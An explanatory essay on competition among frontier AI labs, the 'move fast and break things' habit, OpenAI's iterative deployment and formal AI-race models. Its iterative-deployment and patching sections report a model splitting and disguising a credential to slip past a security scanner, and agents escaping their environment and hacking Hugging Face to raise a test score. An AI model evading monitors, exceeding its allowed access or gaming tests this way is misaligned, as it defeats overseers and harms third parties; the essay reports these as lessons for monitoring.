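# Competition between AI firms for researchers and performance, the "move fast and break things" culture, and how this differs from a military race

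## What AI firms compete for, and the claim that competition makes them rush

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for the same researchers, chips, investors and customers, and for the top places in rankings of system performance. Many people inside and outside these companies believe that this competition leads firms to release products before they are ready. Critics often describe the habit with Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and many writers call the contest an arms race, a term for states building up weapons in response to each other. People who use either phrase tend to assume that rivalry causes haste and that haste causes harm. They may be right, but each of these assumptions needs its own evidence.

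### The competitors in late 2026

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models with performance at or near the best available. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names the four biggest: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), which is Elon Musk's lab and was formerly called xAI. Meta is usually listed fifth. Musk's lab and Meta recovered ground in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), though a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind. In China, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models that score a little lower.

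Microsoft and Amazon both have teams building large models, but Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that their chief executives have said they can accept others taking the lead. This is easier for them to say because each company is also a big investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Who is winning depends on the measure used. Two commentators writing about a week apart called the field a two-horse race but named different pairs of firms. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, chose Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the same model score and were each worth more than a trillion dollars. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, chose Anthropic and Google, because Google owns its chips, its cloud and many products that reach the public.

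The leading AI firms are close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. The scale resembles chess ratings. By the standard chess formula, a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100, and a 79-point lead means they would prefer it to DeepSeek's about 61 times. So a firm can rank first with a product that most users would struggle to tell apart from the fourth-ranked one.

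### What the labs need, and how one thing buys another

The biggest bill is for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors. A month later, Parekh put the commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Compute is scarce enough that rivals rent it from each other. Anthropic pays SpaceX, the owner of Grok, $15 billion a year under a deal that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

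Pejic argues that cash often translates "linearly to model quality". That seems too strong. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, ranked five labs for the 2026 race. It placed Anthropic last for compute but first for its model, and xAI second for compute but fourth for its model. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the view that labs need money and that how well they use it depends on something else. FutureSearch also ranked Anthropic first for talent.

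Researchers can attract money before their companies have built anything. David Silver, who had led work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at DeepMind, founded the start-up Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and FutureSearch found no models, papers or products from the company. Investors were paying for Silver and the people he could recruit.

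AI firms compete for customers, who bring in revenue and notice which model is better. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion. Anthropic's sales grew 45% that quarter. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing and partly blames the products, since users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A firm that can fall behind its competitors within a quarter has a reason to hurry its next release.

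Rank matters because few buyers can judge a model for themselves. State of AI, which makes yearly predictions about the field, argues that practitioners, buyers, policymakers and the press use public leaderboards to decide who is ahead. A lead can be brief. In the research group Epoch AI's index of model capability, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it sixteen days later, by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores.

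Meeting one of these needs helps a firm meet the others. A strong model wins customers and investors, their money pays for compute and staff, and the staff build the next model. The hardest link to document is whether a strong model attracts new staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits came because of some responsible practice the company was known for, which is a different attraction from a model's high score. More recently, models have also begun to help build their successors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to automate this work completely, so that AI builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

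No firm has pulled away so far, as the leader would if the loop were strong enough. Siegler recalls that Google developed much of the underlying technology, was caught unprepared when the race began in earnest, recovered enough that some observers thought it had won, and then fell behind again. Because a lead is valuable and easy to lose, one would expect firms to feel pressed for time.

### Between training and release

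Before a lab releases a model, its staff run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to score and rank AI models. Some benchmarks are designed to stay hard for years, but Stanford HAI reports that models now score near the maximum within months. Benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, and the results also serve as advertising.

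Other tests check for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or deceiving the people who run the model. The testing window is the time testers have with a model before the company releases it. Some testers work for an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company, such as METR. The company's safety framework is its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When the company releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests and risks.

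The length of a testing window is only a rough guide to the quality of the testing. An evaluator may learn more from ten days with full access to a model than from a month with a restricted version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing external evaluators inside companies with the same continuous access that employees have, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has committed to doing this. Where companies have such evaluators, the number of days before launch is a less useful measure for outsiders than it used to be.

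### The claim, taken apart

The belief that competition makes AI firms rush contains three links:

1. Firms compete for staff and performance.
2. Competition shortens the time they spend on a product before release.
3. The lost time makes the product worse or more dangerous.

Few people dispute that AI firms compete. Evidence of that competition doesn't prove that it makes them rush, though people often present it as if it did. Silver's $1.1 billion, for example, is excellent evidence that investors value researchers, but it doesn't show how long any lab spent testing its models.

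It is harder to tell whether competition shortens testing, because other things shorten it too. A lab may test faster because it has automated the tests, or because the new model is a small revision of one it has already examined. In August 2026 Siegler observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and that OpenAI had paused some development, while competing for staff, scores and stock market listings. This suggests that competition does not always stop firms from slowing down, though without it they might have stopped earlier or for longer. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the slowdown, including a wish to cut spending and a shortage of compute.

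A month lost to competitive pressure matters only if the lab would have used it well. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, losing the same amount of time does more damage in 2026 than it did in 2023. But even a company that tests a product for months can miss a serious fault.

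### Rival answers

Four answers to the question of what competition does to safety recur in the debate.

- Competition cuts safety: each firm lowers its safety effort because the others have lowered theirs or may do so, a process that Amodei and many critics call a race to the bottom.
- Early release is how developers learn safety: users find faults that no test team would think of, so releasing systems early and in steps, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, makes later systems safer than a long wait would.
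- A careful firm at the front can raise standards, because rivals copy whatever wins it staff and customers.
- Customers, courts and regulators already punish haste, so a firm that releases a bad product stands to lose more than it gains.

The three replies are objections to different parts of the three-link claim. Someone who believes in iterative deployment can accept that competition leads to earlier releases but deny that this does harm. People who give either of the other two replies accept that firms compete but deny that competition only pushes them to move faster.

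In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how a careful leader can make its rivals more careful. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. On this account, competition for researchers encourages caution, whereas the three-link claim treats it as a source of haste. Amodei concedes, however, that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a firm that leads the field also speeds it up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about, and sees the present rush for market share and investor cash as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The mechanism is plausible, but the main account of it comes from the head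 of Anthropic, the company it reflects well on.

There is some evidence that AI firms already face penalties for rushing. SpaceX listed the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York among the risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus fits this view less well. The company warned that customers might delay or forgo buying its products because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The threat to sales came from that refusal, not from haste. Anthropic also told investors, Nolan reports, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability for such an incident would deter a firm less if the firm could never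 pay for the damage.

### What the evidence can show about cause

Anyone who says that competition made a firm rush is comparing what the firm did with what it would have done if its rivals had been weaker or further behind. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so all evidence about that is indirect.

Formal models, in which a researcher writes down the firms' aims and works out their best choices, can show that rational firms would cut corners under stated conditions, but not whether OpenAI or Google meets those conditions. Experiments come closest to isolating cause, because the researcher can raise the competitive pressure and hold everything else fixed. But volunteers in a simulated race may not act like people running a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

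Data on hiring and release dates describe real firms, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of competition. As competition grew, models and testing tools also developed and more money was at stake, and any of these changes could have shortened testing. Investigators can sometimes trace the events behind a single launch closely enough to find that its date moved after a rival's announcement. But people investigate the launches that went badly, so these cases don't show how often rushed products turn out fine.

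Staff have inside knowledge of how their companies make decisions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement carries weight because its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief science officer of Anthropic, who have a say in what their labs do. But it is an appeal for government help, signed by people who agreed with it, and it reports the pressure without measuring its effects.

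Company documents need the most care. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that risk warnings in a prospectus inform investors and also protect the company from later lawsuits, so a company has reason to list risks it thinks are remote. Safety frameworks are more useful where they state what a company will do if a rival moves first, though written permission to relax a rule doesn't prove that anyone has relaxed it. Public statements can leave a company's motive unclear. Berkowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Pejic gives a financial reason for staying private, which is that investors would probably value OpenAI far below its last private target of $1.25 trillion. Both reasons could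 be true, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one counted.

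## "Move fast and break things": where it came from and when it makes sense

A firm can hurry because a rival is close behind or simply out of habit. The best-known slogan for this habit, "move fast and break things", comes from Facebook, which dropped it in 2014 after finding that it wasted time. Whether the habit makes sense depends mostly on how hard mistakes are to fix, which varies widely among AI products.

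### From "break things" to "stable infra"

Facebook's staff were already saying "move fast and break things" when Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, explained the motto to investors in the *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (2012). Facebook filed the letter on February 1, 2012, before selling shares to the public. Zuckerberg wrote that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missing opportunities. He argued that moving fast lets a company build more and learn faster, and that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* also quotes his blunter remark that it is more useful to make things happen and apologise later than to dot every i and get nothing done.

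Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, thinks outsiders misread the slogan. In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, he compares a company to a hiker who has climbed the nearest hill and must go down before climbing the much higher mountains beyond it. Facebook did this when it opened its network for college students to everyone, at the risk that the students would leave. On this reading, "break things" meant breaking the company's own successful product, and quality didn't have to suffer.

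Zuckerberg gave a plainer account at Facebook's developer conference on April 30, 2014. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he said Facebook had been willing to tolerate a few bugs to move fast, but stopping to fix them "was slowing us down more than we were actually improving our speed". The new motto was "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure).

Along with it, Facebook promised to support the core tools that outside apps relied on, such as its login button, for at least two years after changing them, and to fix major bugs within 48 hours. It would keep experimenting, but would label experimental features. By then its platform was handling almost half a trillion requests a day, about 20 times as many as a few years earlier, so a careless change could break far more than before. Developers had long complained that Facebook's updates broke their apps, according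 to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*, and the company wanted to attract more developers.

Facebook gave up breaking things because it slowed the company down. Breaking things took up engineers' time and tried the patience of outside developers, and Facebook felt both effects directly. When Zuckerberg explained the change, he didn't mention harm to people who lacked the influence that engineers and developers had over the company.

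### Small trials and rapid growth

Startup Lessons Learned (2012), a blog by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, reprinted the investor letter on the day Facebook filed it. Ries also popularised a related idea, the minimum viable product, which is the simplest version of a product that lets a team find out whether people want it. A team might learn from a crude version in a month that nobody wants the product, rather than spend two years perfecting it first.

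Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, later introduced the term "blitzscaling" for growing very fast before a business is efficient. The company accepts waste and mistakes because it expects whoever gets big first to keep the market.

Building a minimum viable product and blitzscaling have opposite effects on the number of people a fault can reach, though people often treat them as one philosophy. A team can release a minimum viable product to a few hundred users and drop it if it fails, while blitzscaling puts an unfinished product in front of millions. They also have different purposes. A firm with no rivals would still want to know whether anyone likes its product, but it would have little reason to blitzscale unless another firm might take the market. Blitzscaling also assumes that an early lead lasts, and in AI leads have so far been short.

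### Why it can pay to release first and repair later

Software firms have an economic reason to ship products with known or suspected faults. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. A software firm pays its engineers once to write a patch (an update that corrects the fault) and can then send it to every customer for almost nothing, whereas a car maker that discovers a bad brake has to pay to repair every car.

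The cost of repair therefore stays about the same however many customers there are, but the revenue from an early release grows with each one. Suppose a patch costs $1 million to write and each customer would pay $1 to have the program a month sooner. With 100,000 customers, an early release earns $100,000, so the firm does better to wait and fix the fault first. With ten million customers, it earns $10 million, and the patch costs a tenth of that. This is why the firm in *Sell First, Fix Later* releases earlier, with more bugs, when its market is larger.

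Users can gain as well. A program with some faults in March may be more useful to them than a polished one in June, if they can tolerate the faults until the patches arrive. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society as a whole. Presumably this is because users would get much of the benefit of an earlier release, and the monopolist can't charge them for all of it.

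In a 2003 working version of the paper, Arora and colleagues also examined competition between two firms. The firm whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching it. So competition does lead to earlier releases and lower initial quality, as critics of the AI industry claim, but customers may still be better off if patches can fix the problems.

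In an example with invented numbers, releasing a product a month early might earn 100 and carry a 10% chance of a fault that another month of testing would have caught.

| Kind of fault | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Result of releasing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch fixes it | 50 | 5 | Gain of 95 |
| Nobody can undo the damage | 5,000 | 500 | Loss of 400 |
| Nobody can undo the damage, and the firm pays a tenth of it | 500 to the firm, 4,500 to others | 50 to the firm, 450 to others | Gain of 50 for the firm, loss of 450 for others |

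Testing for another month would be foolish if a patch can fix the fault. Releasing early is a terrible bet with the irreversible fault, but a firm that pays only a tenth of the damage will still want to do it. At these odds, early release breaks even when the total cost of a fault is 1,000.

If waiting a month would also lose the firm 500 in business to a rival, then waiting costs it 500, while releasing early costs it 400 on average. The firm will release early, even if it has to pay for all the damage. Society gains nothing to make up for the risk, because the 500 would only have moved from one firm to another.

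The example so far assumes that the extra month of testing catches every such fault. If it catches fewer than one in five, waiting is the worse choice even when the damage is irreversible, because the firm gives up 100 to avoid an expected loss of less than 100. People who defend early release in AI often think, similarly, that laboratory tests miss too much to be worth a long delay.

A good record is weak evidence that this calculation favors a firm's approach. A firm that makes ten such launches has about a 35% chance of completing them all without a fault. If it did, its managers would understandably think their way of working was sound, but the eleventh launch would be just as risky as the first.

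### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest argument for early release in AI. OpenAI used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) arriving in a sudden jump. In that case, developers can learn little from weak systems and can only practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next closely enough for developers to learn from it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

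Releases of this kind let developers learn from users. OpenAI also expects them to give society time to adjust and to let people benefit from the technology sooner.

This argument relies heavily on the GPT-2 episode, and OpenAI's description of it has changed. An earlier version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called that kind of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current version uses "outsized" instead. Ijaz, in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, reported that a former senior employee disputed the company's account of its history. Altman still takes the firmer view, writing in *Our principles* (2026) that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously misplaced in retrospect but led the company to discover iterative deployment.

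No disaster followed GPT-2, but one harmless release isn't enough to show whether the caution was a mistake, because a launch with a 10% chance of a serious fault goes well nine times out of ten.

Altman's April 2026 statement is OpenAI's latest general wording of the policy, and it is more cautious than the slogan "release early" suggests. Altman wrote that society has to understand and absorb each new level of AI capability before the next, and that this takes time. Iterative deployment is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. Altman expects periods when developers will have to solve serious problems with governments and other labs before going further.

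The best evidence for the policy appeared three months later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that none of the existing tests had caught. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, whereas older safeguards judged each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

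This is good evidence that tests before release miss things that show up in use. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, under monitoring, and the company could switch the model off, so the episode supports a small trial of the kind Ries recommends much better than it supports a launch to hundreds of millions of people. In the worked example, if damage grows in proportion to the number of users, a trial with one user in a hundred would cut the irreversible fault from 5,000 to 50, the same figure as for the patch.

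Releasing in steps also requires time between releases. A company that ships a new model before it has learned how people used the last one takes on the risks of early release but misses most of the lessons. If competition shortens that time, it damages the process that is supposed to make early release safe. Altman seems to accept some of this. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

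### Which AI faults a company can patch

Faults in a hosted chatbot's manner are the easiest to correct, because the model runs on the company's own computers and users reach it over the internet. If it flatters people or refuses reasonable requests, the company can retrain it, change its instructions or bring back the previous version, and everyone gets the correction at once without installing anything. For faults like these, the logic of *Sell First, Fix Later* applies even more strongly to AI than to ordinary software.

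But correcting a product doesn't help people it has already hurt, such as someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. A quick correction may also be impossible. In an essay for the first anniversary of ChatGPT, De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, two academics in Ireland, objected that "move fast and break things" assumes firms can fix problems quickly, and gave two cases where they could not.

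One case concerns algorithms that US courts used to advise judges on which defendants to release before trial. Courts hoped the algorithms would reduce racial bias, but fewer black defendants went free. Engineers released many new versions without success. In 2019, 17 years after the system's introduction, a researcher found that the problem was how judges used it. They were more likely to overrule the advice when it clashed with their stereotypes, which changes to the software alone could not have fixed. In the other case, the Dutch welfare system used algorithms to detect fraud, and these treated ethnic origin and nationality as important risk factors. The scale of the problem took years to emerge. By then officials had demanded hundreds of thousands of euros from people over simple mistakes on forms, and some of those people had killed themselves.

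Public authorities ran both systems, so neither is an example of a company racing a rival. But both show that faults can take a long time to fix, and that people other than the developer may bear the harm in the meantime.

Companies have much less control over a model once they publish its weights, the numbers set during training that make it work. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't delete the old copies or make people switch. Other people can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. OpenAI accepts that companies should consider how a malicious user could modify a model before they release its weights. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests giving only trusted users access to them, or releasing what the models produce but not the models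 themselves.

Harm can also occur before there is any product to release, and being careful about launch dates does not prevent it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment they were meant to stay in. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

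Before the break-in, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after the break-in. It paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for written safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues.

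So the company that has argued hardest for learning through release now holds that some of the danger arises before release. For that danger, the pace of training matters more than the time spent testing before launch, and a firm that tests every product patiently could still train its models recklessly.

Critics of gradual release also argue that even a harmless chatbot that works perfectly can do damage by speeding up AI development across the field. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the objection. Forecasters had put superintelligence at around 2043, which gave safety researchers some twenty years to learn how to control it. If popular products draw in money and advance the technology, those researchers get fewer years, and no patch can restore the lost time.

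The strength of this objection depends on what researchers would have done with the extra years. If they can learn little without capable models to study, as Amodei said of the models of 2023, some of the lost time was less valuable than it seems. But that is a reason to build and study models, and it doesn't show that selling them to the public was necessary.

### Telling habit from competition

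Facebook's culture is hard to separate from its fear of competitors. Rickard's *Facebook's Culture Book (2012)* quotes a warning from the company's employee handbook: "If we don't create the thing that kills Facebook, someone else will." Bosworth's defence of the motto includes the line "The competition will be brave." Employees who have learned to expect a competitor will hurry even when they can't see one.

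Competition can also make a firm more careful. Facebook made its 2014 promises partly to win over developers, who were tired of having their apps broken and could build for other platforms instead. But many of the people an AI system might harm have no such choice, and some of them will not be its customers.

In late 2026, leading AI firms showed restraint despite strong competition. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its training environment, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei described the delay as a precaution,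 not a response to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both have an interest in looking responsible. Still, like the pauses Siegler noted in August, the delays are evidence that close rivals don't always force a firm to go at full speed. But the firms' leaders think restraint has drawbacks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Yet they want shared limits on superintelligence, partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

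To separate the effects of habit and competition, a researcher would need a case where one changed and the other didn't. Suppose a failed training run puts a lab's closest rival out of contention for six months. If the lab then tests its next model for longer, competition was probably setting the pace. If it ships as fast as ever, habit is a better explanation. The opposite case is a change of leadership in an unchanged market. Facebook in 2014 comes close, since it changed its motto while still competing with Apple and Google, but the company had also grown and its mistakes had become more expensive.

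Comparing products within a firm would also help. Most large AI companies make some products that have close competitors and some that don't, including tools for their own staff. A company that cuts corners on all of them is probably not doing it because of rivals. Internal messages from the time, if anyone can get them, are even better evidence, and much stronger than an executive's recollection a year later.

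Even good evidence that firms rush out of habit might not rule out competition as a cause. If the market drove out slow firms years ago, competition is partly responsible for the survivors' habits, which could continue after the rivalry ends. A joint slowdown by the leading labs would be an unusually good test of whether firms still hurry because of each other. Those that had hurried only for that reason should start testing their products for longer, and any that carried on as before would need another reason for hurrying.

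## Formal models of firms racing to build AI

Economists modelled races between firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several firms compete for one invention. Each decides once how much to spend on research, and the first to succeed takes the prize. With more firms in the race, each spends less but the invention arrives sooner, and society loses because firms duplicate each other's work. In later models, firms could watch each other's progress, and one that fell far behind might give up. A firm in these patent races risked only its money. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that research in such models creates no danger that all the competitors share. Models of AI races add that danger and let a firm go faster by accepting more risk.

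### Capability minus safety

Most later work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- **Capability (c)** is how fast a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
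- **Safety level (s)** is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Score** is capability minus safety, c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
- **Disaster** depends only on the winner. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

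Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know these figures, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The runner-up can beat that score with any safety level below 0.7, so winning is worth almost 0.7 to it. Letting the leader succeed is worth only 0.5, so the runner-up will cut its precautions and win.

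The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.6, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The leader's score is then 0.3, and the runner-up would have to drop its safety level to just under 0.3 to win. Winning at that level is worth just under 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The runner-up therefore stays behind, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

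In general, if Δ is the leader's margin in capability, the runner-up expects s − Δ from overtaking and (1 − e)s from staying behind. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety level is its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster in several cases is:

| Leader's margin | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
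| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The runner-up never wins in any of these cases, and its own precautions never matter. It makes the race dangerous just by being close.

The model measures a lead relative to what a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions, and nobody has measured that gain for a real lab. If dropping every safety test would save a lab only a week, even a narrow lead could be large in this sense. Today's labs have very similar leaderboard scores, but that isn't enough to place them in the top row.

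### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following figures when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. At this value of µ, the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
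|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, risk rises with the number of teams. When all capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own would be. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

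Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Without this information, a team can only choose a level of safety that suits the average case. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues considered such ignorance fairly realistic, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs in 2026 know much more about each other, from leaderboards and frequent releases.

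Misjudging a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

Enmity is the part of the model that firms could most easily change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes the prize for winning smaller and gives the losers some satisfaction from the donations. Suppose both teams in the first example pledge half, and regard the donated half as 40% as bad as a disaster. This effectively lowers enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 4%. Bova and colleagues find that firms have most reason to join when the race is most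 dangerous. But firms also have to believe that the winner will pay, and by then it may be powerful enough to disrupt any attempt to enforce the pledge.

### Choosing between safe and unsafe many times over

Real firms make safety choices repeatedly during a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this by dividing the race into many rounds. In each round a player chooses SAFE, which costs a little, or UNSAFE, which is free and moves the player along faster. The players share a small income in every round, and whoever completes all the rounds first takes a large prize.

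A player that chooses UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and this becomes more likely the more often it skips precautions. It may also be caught and lose that round's income. Some players always choose SAFE, some always choose UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread through the population. Researchers have since had human volunteers play a game based on this one.

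The outcome depends first on the length of the race. In the short version, the prize is 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, so the ordinary income of 4 hardly matters. If UNSAFE is 1.5 times as fast as SAFE, there are two thresholds.

The first is about what is best for the players as a group. If everyone is unsafe, the prize takes two-thirds as long to win, which makes it worth 1.5 times as much per round, but a setback may destroy it. Everyone is better off being safe when the risk of a setback is above 33%.

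For an individual, however, playing safe against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe wins either half the prize or nothing, which averages a quarter. An unsafe player wins either all of it or half, which averages three-quarters, and does so 1.5 times as fast. Before counting setbacks, being unsafe is therefore 4.5 times as profitable. Safe play spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 78%.

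When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the firms would do better to be safe, yet they drift into being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and find that, in a short race, regulation helps only there. Above 78%, firms are careful anyway. Below 33%, a rule that forced them to be careful would delay a prize worth the risk. The dilemma zone grows as more firms join, because one unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones.

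In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the steady income matters more. Safe players and copiers now do well, and the dilemma is reversed, with players at fairly low risks being more cautious than is good for them as a group. Closer monitoring makes this worse, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking might need encouragement.

The "social welfare" that regulation can raise or lower in these models is the average payoff to the players. In the main model, a setback harms only the player that took the risk. In an extended version, it also harms other racers. Neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. The finding that regulation can lower social welfare is therefore about developers' earnings, and a government that also counted the public's losses would want safety at much lower levels of risk.

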